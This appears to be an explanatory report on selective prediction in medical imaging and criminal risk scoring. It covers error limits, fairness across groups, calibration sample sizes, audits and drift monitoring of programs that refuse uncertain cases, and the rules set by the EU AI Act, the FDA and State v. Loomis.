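A hospital that doesn't want to weigh one harm against another can set separate error limits for "sick" and "healthy" predictions. It could run a copy of SafePredict for each, because the prediction is made before SafePredict releases or withholds it. In the endoscopy test, a 5% limit on each kind of prediction would have allowed the "abnormal" predictions, which were wrong 4% of the time, but not the "normal" ones.

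A limit on the share of "healthy" answers that are wrong doesn't limit the share of sick patients who are called healthy. If 2% of patients are sick, a program that calls everyone healthy misses every sick patient, yet only 2% of its "healthy" answers are wrong, so the limit has to be well below 2% to be of any use.

The hospital can also set a minimum sensitivity directly. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues suggest choosing the coverage that achieves it on local images. But finding enough sick patients is difficult. At a prevalence of 2%, a calibration set of 1,000 patients contains only 20 who are sick. Even if the program detects all 20, the true share it misses could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses at most 5% would take at least 59 sick patients with no misses, or about 3,000 patients in total.

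### How refusal can widen the gap between groups

A system can meet a 5% error target even if every answer is wrong for a group that makes up 5% of the answered patients, as long as every other answer is correct. Mehrtens and colleagues give a less extreme example with conformal prediction. If 95% of a clinic's patients are white and 5% are Black, hit rates of 92% for white patients and 62% for Black patients still average just over 90%.

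Refusing more cases can make such differences larger. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested confidence thresholds on five datasets. Average accuracy rose in all five, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others or lost accuracy. In one test, the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Refusing half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

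Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin* of each prediction, which equals the program's confidence if the prediction is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. With a threshold of 1, the program refuses every case with a margin between −1 and 1. The table applies this threshold to three imaginary groups whose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

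| Average margin | Error rate before refusals | Error rate after refusals | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.9% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 17.8% | 38% |
| −0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33% |

In the top row, the program makes few errors and is rarely confident in them, so the threshold catches most of them. In the bottom row, it is wrong more often than right, and it makes many of its errors with enough confidence to pass the threshold. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric distributions of this general shape, raising the threshold improves a group's accuracy if at least half of the predictions for that group were right to begin with, and lowers it otherwise.

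One of the datasets Jones and colleagues used consists of chest X-rays, which the program checked for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest tube, so a program can learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. Accuracy was worst for patients who had the fluid but no tube or other support device, and refusing more cases didn't consistently improve accuracy for them. These patients may not have been diagnosed or treated yet, so they are the ones a hospital most needs the program to find. The researchers chose training images so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of them, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary hospital data.

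Training the program to minimize the loss of whichever group is doing worst can help. When Jones and colleagues did this, the groups had similar accuracy before any refusals, and refusing more cases then improved accuracy for the worst group in all five datasets. But this training requires knowing which group each person in the training data belongs to, and hospitals don't always record that.

### Equal error rates with unequal refusals

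A hospital could instead give each group its own threshold, aiming for a 5% error rate in every group. In the table, the system would then answer for about 96% of the group in the top row but only about 2% of the group in the middle row. Nearly everyone in the middle group would have to wait for a specialist or have more tests, even though the error rates would look fair. No threshold would achieve a 5% error rate for the group in the bottom row.

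*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, where refusing cases can widen existing disparities. Refusals can also vary with age, as at the German diabetes hospital, where the software mostly rejected the eye photographs of older patients.

A study of a heart-attack screening program shows how correcting unequal error rates can make refusal rates more unequal. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used answers from 442,067 people in a US health survey to predict whether each had ever had a heart attack. They built conformal prediction sets with a target hit rate of 90%, but the sets contained the true answer for only 86% of men and 82% of adults over 60. Calibrating separately by sex and age brought every group up to the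 target. Separate calibration adds answers to the sets of groups that fell short, so more of their sets are likely to contain both yes and no. A clinic that refused these cases would probably have to follow up more of its older patients.

Whether unequal refusal is unfair depends largely on what happens to refused patients. The group with more refusals may be better off if its refused patients see a doctor who is better than the program, but it is probably worse off if they wait ten weeks, as some patients in Thailand did. A hospital therefore needs to know the error rate, the refusal rate and the typical delay for each group.

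Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a similar conflict between kinds of error. With one threshold for everyone, the program detected 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Over repeated runs, this gap averaged 12.8 percentage points, and separate thresholds for men and women reduced it to 1.3. But the separate thresholds also nearly doubled the difference between men and women in how often a positive result was right, from 3.8 to 7.0 points. Removing sex from the model still left a detection gap of 4.3 points, because other survey answers partly reveal a person's sex.

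### Race and refusal in the COMPAS data

COMPAS is a commercial risk score for defendants. The news organisation ProPublica published a dataset that includes the age, sex, race and charges of people scored with COMPAS, and whether they reoffended.

Programs that predict reoffending face the same conflict as the heart-attack program if reoffending is more common in one group than another. Suppose 500 of 1,000 defendants in one group reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, a program flags 70% of those who reoffend and 20% of those who don't.

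| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders not flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 100 | 140 |
| Error rate | 25% | 23% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 22% | 40% |

Someone who won't reoffend has the same chance of a false flag in either group, but a judge should trust a flag less in the second group. Unless the program becomes perfect, it can't make its flags equally reliable for both groups without treating them differently in some other way. The overall error rates don't show this difference because they are almost the same for both groups.

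Madras and colleagues used the COMPAS data to test whether deferral could reduce racial differences. They divided defendants into Black and non-Black, and penalized their program for differences between the two groups in false alarms and misses. In one test, the stand-in for a judge was strongly biased by race, and the program adapted by deferring a different share of each group's cases to it. This unequal deferral gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than a method that ignored the stand-in's bias.

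In one version of their method, Madras and colleagues allow separate thresholds for each group. A judge might then see the program's prediction for one defendant but not for another with the same score, because their races differ. A court might find that hard to defend, but ignoring race would leave the judge's bias in place.

The accuracy figures don't transfer easily to real courts. The stand-in for a judge had an error rate of 24%, compared with 29% for a basic program, but Madras and colleagues had given it data on whether each defendant went on to reoffend violently. In some cases that data revealed the right answer, which no judge can know in advance.

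### Guarantees for each group

Calibrating a separate threshold for each group can guarantee an error rate in every group, but each group then needs enough labelled cases. As in the earlier calibration example, a group with 80 answers has a much higher upper bound on its error rate than one with 800, even if their measured error rates are the same. Running a separate copy of SafePredict for each group has a similar drawback. If 10,000 expected answers are divided equally among ten groups, the amount by which the bound exceeds the set error rate rises from 1.6 percentage points to 5.0 in each group.

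*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for how small a group can be in conformal prediction. Suppose a program forecasts a measurement and a clinic wants a range around the forecast that contains the true value 95% of the time. The clinic needs at least 19 past patients from the group. With fewer, the usual method makes the range infinite, which amounts to refusing the whole group. If the clinic instead bases the range on the largest error among n past patients, the range contains the true value with a probability of only n/(n + 1), or 91% for 10 patients.

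Zhong and colleagues tested this on forecasts of brain measurements and memory scores in two studies of Alzheimer's disease, calibrating either on all patients together or on each group separately. In 57 of 68 combinations of high-risk group, forecasting model and target, at least one method fell more than a percentage point short. In their abstract, they attribute all 57 shortfalls to calibrating on everyone together, but their detailed results suggest that small groups were the larger problem. For one forecasting model in the first study, which had 400 patients, calibrating together fell short in 6 of 18 combinations and calibrating separately fell short in 15.

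The table shows two of the groups, with a target of 95%. The combined method borrows calibration cases from other rounds of the experiment and never makes a group's range narrower than the common range.

| | Calibrated together | Calibrated separately | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 gene variant, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| Severe symptoms | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |

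The forecasts had larger errors for patients with severe symptoms, so a single range for all patients was too narrow for them. Data from more patients wouldn't have fixed this. They needed their own range, but the study had too few of them to calibrate one in the usual way. The combined method helped both groups by widening their ranges. A clinic that refuses cases with wide ranges would refuse these patients more often.

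Separate calibration can also overcorrect. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) divided people into 12 groups by race and education, with a target hit rate of 90%. A common threshold gave hit rates from 86.7% to 92.3%. Separate thresholds raised the lowest rate, for Black college graduates, to 92.5%. But they also raised the hit rate in groups already above the target and widened the gap between groups. A compromise that limited how far each group's threshold could move had smaller side effects.

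A program can be equally accurate for two groups and still give error ranges that are too narrow for one of them. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* studied programs that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Predicted doses were about as accurate for Black patients as for others. The ranges around those doses contained the right dose about 90% of the time overall, as intended. They did so less often in every category likely to include Black patients, and in the smallest the shortfall was 20 to 30 percentage points. A system that refused patients with wide ranges would probably refuse too few people in these categories. Equal refusal rates could then be a sign that the program's ranges are too narrow for some groups.

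### Why a guarantee for every individual is out of reach

Smaller groups give a patient more relevant guarantees. A 70-year-old woman with diabetes would rather know the error rate for older women with diabetes than the rate for all patients. But dividing patients into two sexes, five age bands, five ethnic groups and four conditions gives 200 groups. If each group needs at least 59 answered calibration cases to support a 5% limit, the hospital needs at least 11,800 answered cases, and far more in practice because some groups are rare and the program makes mistakes.

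Dividing patients into ever smaller groups eventually leaves each patient in a group of one. No earlier patient had exactly the same scan, age and medical history, so the calibration set contains no cases from that group. Without further assumptions, nothing certain about this patient follows from other patients' results, because the program could be right about all of them and wrong about this one. Zhong and colleagues cite proofs that no useful method can guarantee a hit rate for every individual under all possible distributions of the data.

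A hospital can get closer to controlling the error rate for each patient by assuming that similar patients have similar chances of a wrong prediction, or that a particular formula connects symptoms to disease. SCOUT, for example, assumes a logistic model, and Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are known. If the assumption is wrong for some patients, their error rate may be much higher, and they may be too few to affect the average. So a hospital that keeps errors at 5% among women over 60 can't promise a particular 70-year-old woman that her prediction has a 95% chance of being right.

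## Setting the error rate and checking that it holds

All the methods for limiting errors require someone to choose a target error rate. Kocak and colleagues call this rate ε and leave it to the user. A hospital can base it on how harmful an error is compared with a referral, how often its present staff make errors, and how many referrals they can handle.

### How much an error matters

Suppose the hospital in the earlier examples receives 1,000 scans a week. For each tighter target, the last column of the table shows how often the program would have misread the additional scans it refers.

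| Target | Answered | Wrong | Error rate | Referred | Program's error rate on the added referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 | |
| 5% | 800 | 30 | 3.75% | 200 | 35% |
| 3% | 700 | 19 | 2.7% | 300 | 11% |
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 400 | 7% |
| 1% | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 600 | 4% |

Each cut in the target error rate prevents fewer errors per extra referral than the one before. Moving from 5% to 3% withholds 11 wrong readings for 100 extra referrals, while moving from 2% to 1% withholds 8 for 200 extra. If the hospital considers a wrong reading as bad as 12 unnecessary referrals, Chow's cost rule puts the cut-off at about an 8% chance of error, so it should choose the 3% target.

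This assumes that radiologists read the referred scans correctly. If they would misread 5 of the 100 extra scans referred when the target drops from 5% to 3%, the change would prevent only 6 errors. By this hospital's valuation, that is too few to justify 100 more referrals, so the hospital should keep the 5% target.

### How many referrals staff can handle

Suppose the radiologists have time for 300 referred scans a week. With a 2% target, they receive 400, so the backlog grows by 100 a week. After ten weeks, 1,000 scans are waiting and a new patient waits more than three weeks for a reading. With a 1% target, 3,000 scans are waiting by then, and the wait is ten weeks. The error rate among answered cases stays on target throughout, so monitoring it would not reveal that the service is failing.

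The 3% target uses all of the radiologists' time, so one absence would start a backlog. It also leaves no time for extra referrals if the data change. If the hospital runs SafePredict on top of its threshold, a new scanner that raises the error rate could push referrals from 300 a week towards 1,000. The 5% target uses two thirds of the available time, so it looks like the better choice even though the comparison of harms favoured 3%.

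If staff time can't increase, the hospital could set the coverage instead of the error rate. It would refer the 250 least certain scans each week and publish whatever error rate resulted.

### The error rate of present practice

A 5% error target can be far worse than the care patients already receive. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a 2025 study of bleeding in the brain, compared AI services with radiologists who could see the services' results. The AI services alone missed 4.09% of the haemorrhages and raised false alarms on 12.65% of the scans without one. The radiologists missed 1.09% and raised false alarms on 0.17%.

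Overall, the radiologists were wrong on 0.47% of scans. If their hospital let a program answer alone with a 5% target, it would be accepting more than ten times that error rate. The radiologists' error rate is probably lower on the easier scans that the program would answer.

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports a 2022 poll in which a Danish radiology department asked its employees what error rate they would accept in X-ray reports on knee osteoarthritis. The 44 people in the analysis accepted an average of 11.3% for human readers and 6.8% for AI.

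Answers about AI varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points. This is larger than the average, which suggests that a few very high answers pulled the average up. The respondents included secretaries and administrators but no patients. A poll like this can show what staff will tolerate, but not how the harm of a wrong report compares with the delay caused by a referral.

In court, wrongful detentions harm defendants and wrongful releases harm the public, so a software company has no good claim to decide how many of each are acceptable. That choice seems better left to a legislature or a county council, which voters can hold to account.

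### Proving the claim to an outsider

An outside auditor can test a hospital's claim that its error rate is below 1% by picking answered cases at random and obtaining the correct diagnosis for each, with the difficulties already described for audits. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. So 299 cases without an error would show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

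An auditor who finds errors needs to check more cases. The last column of the table gives the chance that a program with a true error rate of 0.5%, well within the claim, would pass the 1% test.

| Errors allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 5% | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a 0.5% program passes the 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 32% |
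| 2 | 124 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 57% |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 | 77% |

An honest hospital would therefore fail the smallest test more than three times out of four. The auditor also has to choose a row before starting. Suppose an auditor checks 299 cases, extends the sample to 473 after finding an error, and then extends it to 628 if there are still too many errors. A program with a true error rate of exactly 1% would pass one of these checks about 9% of the time, instead of 5%.

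Testing groups separately takes many more cases. If each of ten groups has its own 95% test, the auditor needs 2,990 error-free cases in total. To be 95% confident about all ten groups at once, the auditor needs 528 error-free cases per group, or 5,280 in total. Even a program that makes one error in 1,000 cases would have only about a 0.5% chance of passing that test, so a realistic test would have to allow some errors and use even more cases.

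At the 3% target, the hospital answers 700 scans a week. If it audits 10% of them, it collects 299 labelled cases in a little over four weeks, but it would need almost a year and a half to collect 5,280.

The auditor also needs a record of which predictions the system released, and it must be made before anyone knows the correct diagnosis. Otherwise a hospital could reclassify an error as a refusal. The same record gives the coverage, which the auditor needs to interpret the error rate.

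### Watching the error rate continuously

A program can deteriorate after it passes an audit, so a hospital will want to keep checking. An ordinary 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong each time someone calculates it, and these chances add up over daily checks. Statisticians have developed *anytime-valid* methods, which limit the chance of a mistake over the whole period, however often anyone looks. A simple one for a 5% limit keeps a running score:

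1. Start the score at 1.
2. After each audited case, multiply the score by 3 if the prediction was wrong and by about 0.895 if it was right.
3. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

At a true error rate of 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895, which is 1, so the expected score stays at 1, and at lower error rates it falls. A positive score whose expected value never rises above 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the hospital checks the score after every case for years.

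If a new scanner raises the error rate to 25%, a fresh score reaches 20 after about 20 audited cases on average. An old score takes much longer, for the same reason that SafePredict reacts slowly after a good record. After 1,000 audited cases with an error rate of 2.5%, the score is so close to zero that the alarm would go off only after about 440 more cases at 25%. The hospital can avoid this delay by starting a new score every month and raising the alarm level to 240, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over 12 months at 5% or less.

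Small changes are much harder to detect. At an error rate of 7%, this score tends to fall, so it would probably never trigger the alarm. Multipliers closer to 1 (1.4 and 0.979) would detect the change, but only after about 800 audited cases, or more than 11 weeks at 70 audits a week.

### Answering only while the error rate is provably low

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule than the running score, which lets the program continue until there is evidence against it. Under the stricter rule, the program answers only while there is evidence that it is safe. The system requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an anytime-valid upper bound on the recent error rate. If the bound is above the limit, the system hands cases to people until retraining or a return to an earlier version of the program brings the bound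 back within the limit.

They tested this on CAMELYON17, the lymph-node slides that Mehrtens and colleagues also used, presenting the slides one hospital at a time so that the images changed abruptly. They set the error limit at 20%, and labels arrived 50 steps late.

| Method | Safety violations | Recovery time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm and do nothing | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Refuse uncertain cases | 14 | 160 | 9.8 |
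| Retrain on a fixed schedule | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Adapt the program continuously | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Choose a response without the bound | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Choose a response with the bound | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

Refusing uncertain cases removed about two thirds of the violations. The rest presumably came from images that the program misclassified with high confidence, and checking a sample of the labels caught those as well. Lamaakal and colleagues chose the units for the costs, with 0.3 for handing cases to people and 12 for retraining, so a hospital would have to substitute its own figures. Their main results also omit coverage, so it's unclear how much work the successful method left for people.

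A clinic would need a limit much lower than 20%, and checking it would take many more labels. If a program's true error rate is about 2.5%, the clinic would typically need about 208 labelled cases to show that the rate is below 5%, even with a bound meant to be checked only once. Collecting them would take about three weeks at 70 audits a week, and an anytime-valid bound would need more cases. A newly installed program would have to run in the background for at least that long while radiologists read every scan.

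### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is evidence that the error rate has risen, but it doesn't show why. The safest response is to stop releasing predictions until someone finds the cause. If the alarm followed a software update, the hospital can go back to the previous version. If it followed the arrival of a new scanner, the hospital has to recalibrate the threshold or retrain the program on images from that scanner.

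Recalibration is quick, but it can't start until there are enough labelled cases from after the change. Lamaakal and colleagues allow it only while the upper bound is still within the limit.

Stopping the program in the example sends all 1,000 scans a week to radiologists who have time for 300. A hospital that reduced its staff after installing the program may have no safe way to switch it off. It could postpone less urgent readings or arrange help from another hospital, but it needs to plan this before the first alarm.

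A court can stop using a risk score the same day it detects a problem, but it detects problems late. The violent-arrest forecasts that Berk and colleagues studied covered 21 months, so a court might use a faulty score for nearly two years before it had complete results for the first defendants.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers and users of systems that it classifies as high-risk. A system can enter this class in two ways. According to *High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the first applies to products covered by existing EU safety laws, including the Medical Devices Regulation, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. A diagnostic program that needs such an assessment is therefore high-risk.

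The other route is through a list of sensitive uses. According to the European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of official examples, the list includes software that criminal courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The Commission puts this software under law enforcement even though judges use it, and it can't qualify for an exemption because it involves profiling. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* covers tools that help judges apply the law, such as a program that drafts a ruling or suggests one from the outcomes of similar cases. Programs that only transcribe hearings or assign cases to judges aren't included.

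Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include the court tools, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A manufacturer might therefore hesitate to add a refusal option to a system already in use if regulators would treat it as a significant change.

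*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy throughout a system's life. Developers must state in the instructions for use what that level is and how they measured it. *Recital 74* adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Neither text gives a numerical error rate.

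Article 15 doesn't mention refusals either. It allows developers to make a system more robust with backup or fail-safe plans, which could reasonably include referral to a clinician. But a developer could declare an error rate of 2% among answered cases without stating that the program answers only 60% of all cases, unless regulators decide that coverage is one of the relevant measures. The article also requires safeguards against feedback loops in systems that keep learning, which would apply to a program that retrains on labels its own predictions helped to select.

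The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. These powers let a person reject an answer the program has given, but the article doesn't mention refusals, where the program gives no answer. Refusals can't replace human oversight, because the remaining errors are in the cases the program answers. A hospital that lets software clear scans without a human reading them would still need someone able to intervene in those cases.

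For medical devices, even these requirements may shrink. Under the Omnibus, the Commission can limit specific duties where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection.

### Diagnostic devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration judges each diagnostic device on evidence for its intended use and has no general limit on error rates. The eye-screening trial of IDx-DR had a sensitivity target of 85%, but that target applied only to this device and disease. The FDA's regulation for retinal diagnostic software requires manufacturers to measure sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, but it sets no minimum for any of them and no maximum for the share of patients who get no result.

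The FDA's rules also affect how a hospital can respond to an alarm, since changing the threshold of an authorized device may require a new review. Manufacturers can avoid this by getting the agency to approve a plan for future changes in advance. A plan that covered recalibration on local patients would let hospitals respond much faster.

### Risk scores at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known American ruling on risk scores, Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had considered a COMPAS score whose method the developer kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that this didn't violate his right to due process. But it barred judges from using such scores to set the severity of a sentence, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

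The court also required a written warning in any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. The warning must tell the judge that the developer keeps the method secret, that nobody had yet validated the score on Wisconsin's population, that some studies raise questions about its treatment of minority offenders, and that such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change. Judges must also bear in mind that the score identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not individuals.

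The court's ruling discusses studies of the score's accuracy but sets no numerical error rate. It also doesn't consider software that withholds a score. The nearest equivalent is guidance the court quoted from Wisconsin's corrections department, which expects staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases and encourages them to override it when they do. Staff make these overrides after seeing the score. A judge could receive a score with every required warning and still not know how often such scores are wrong.
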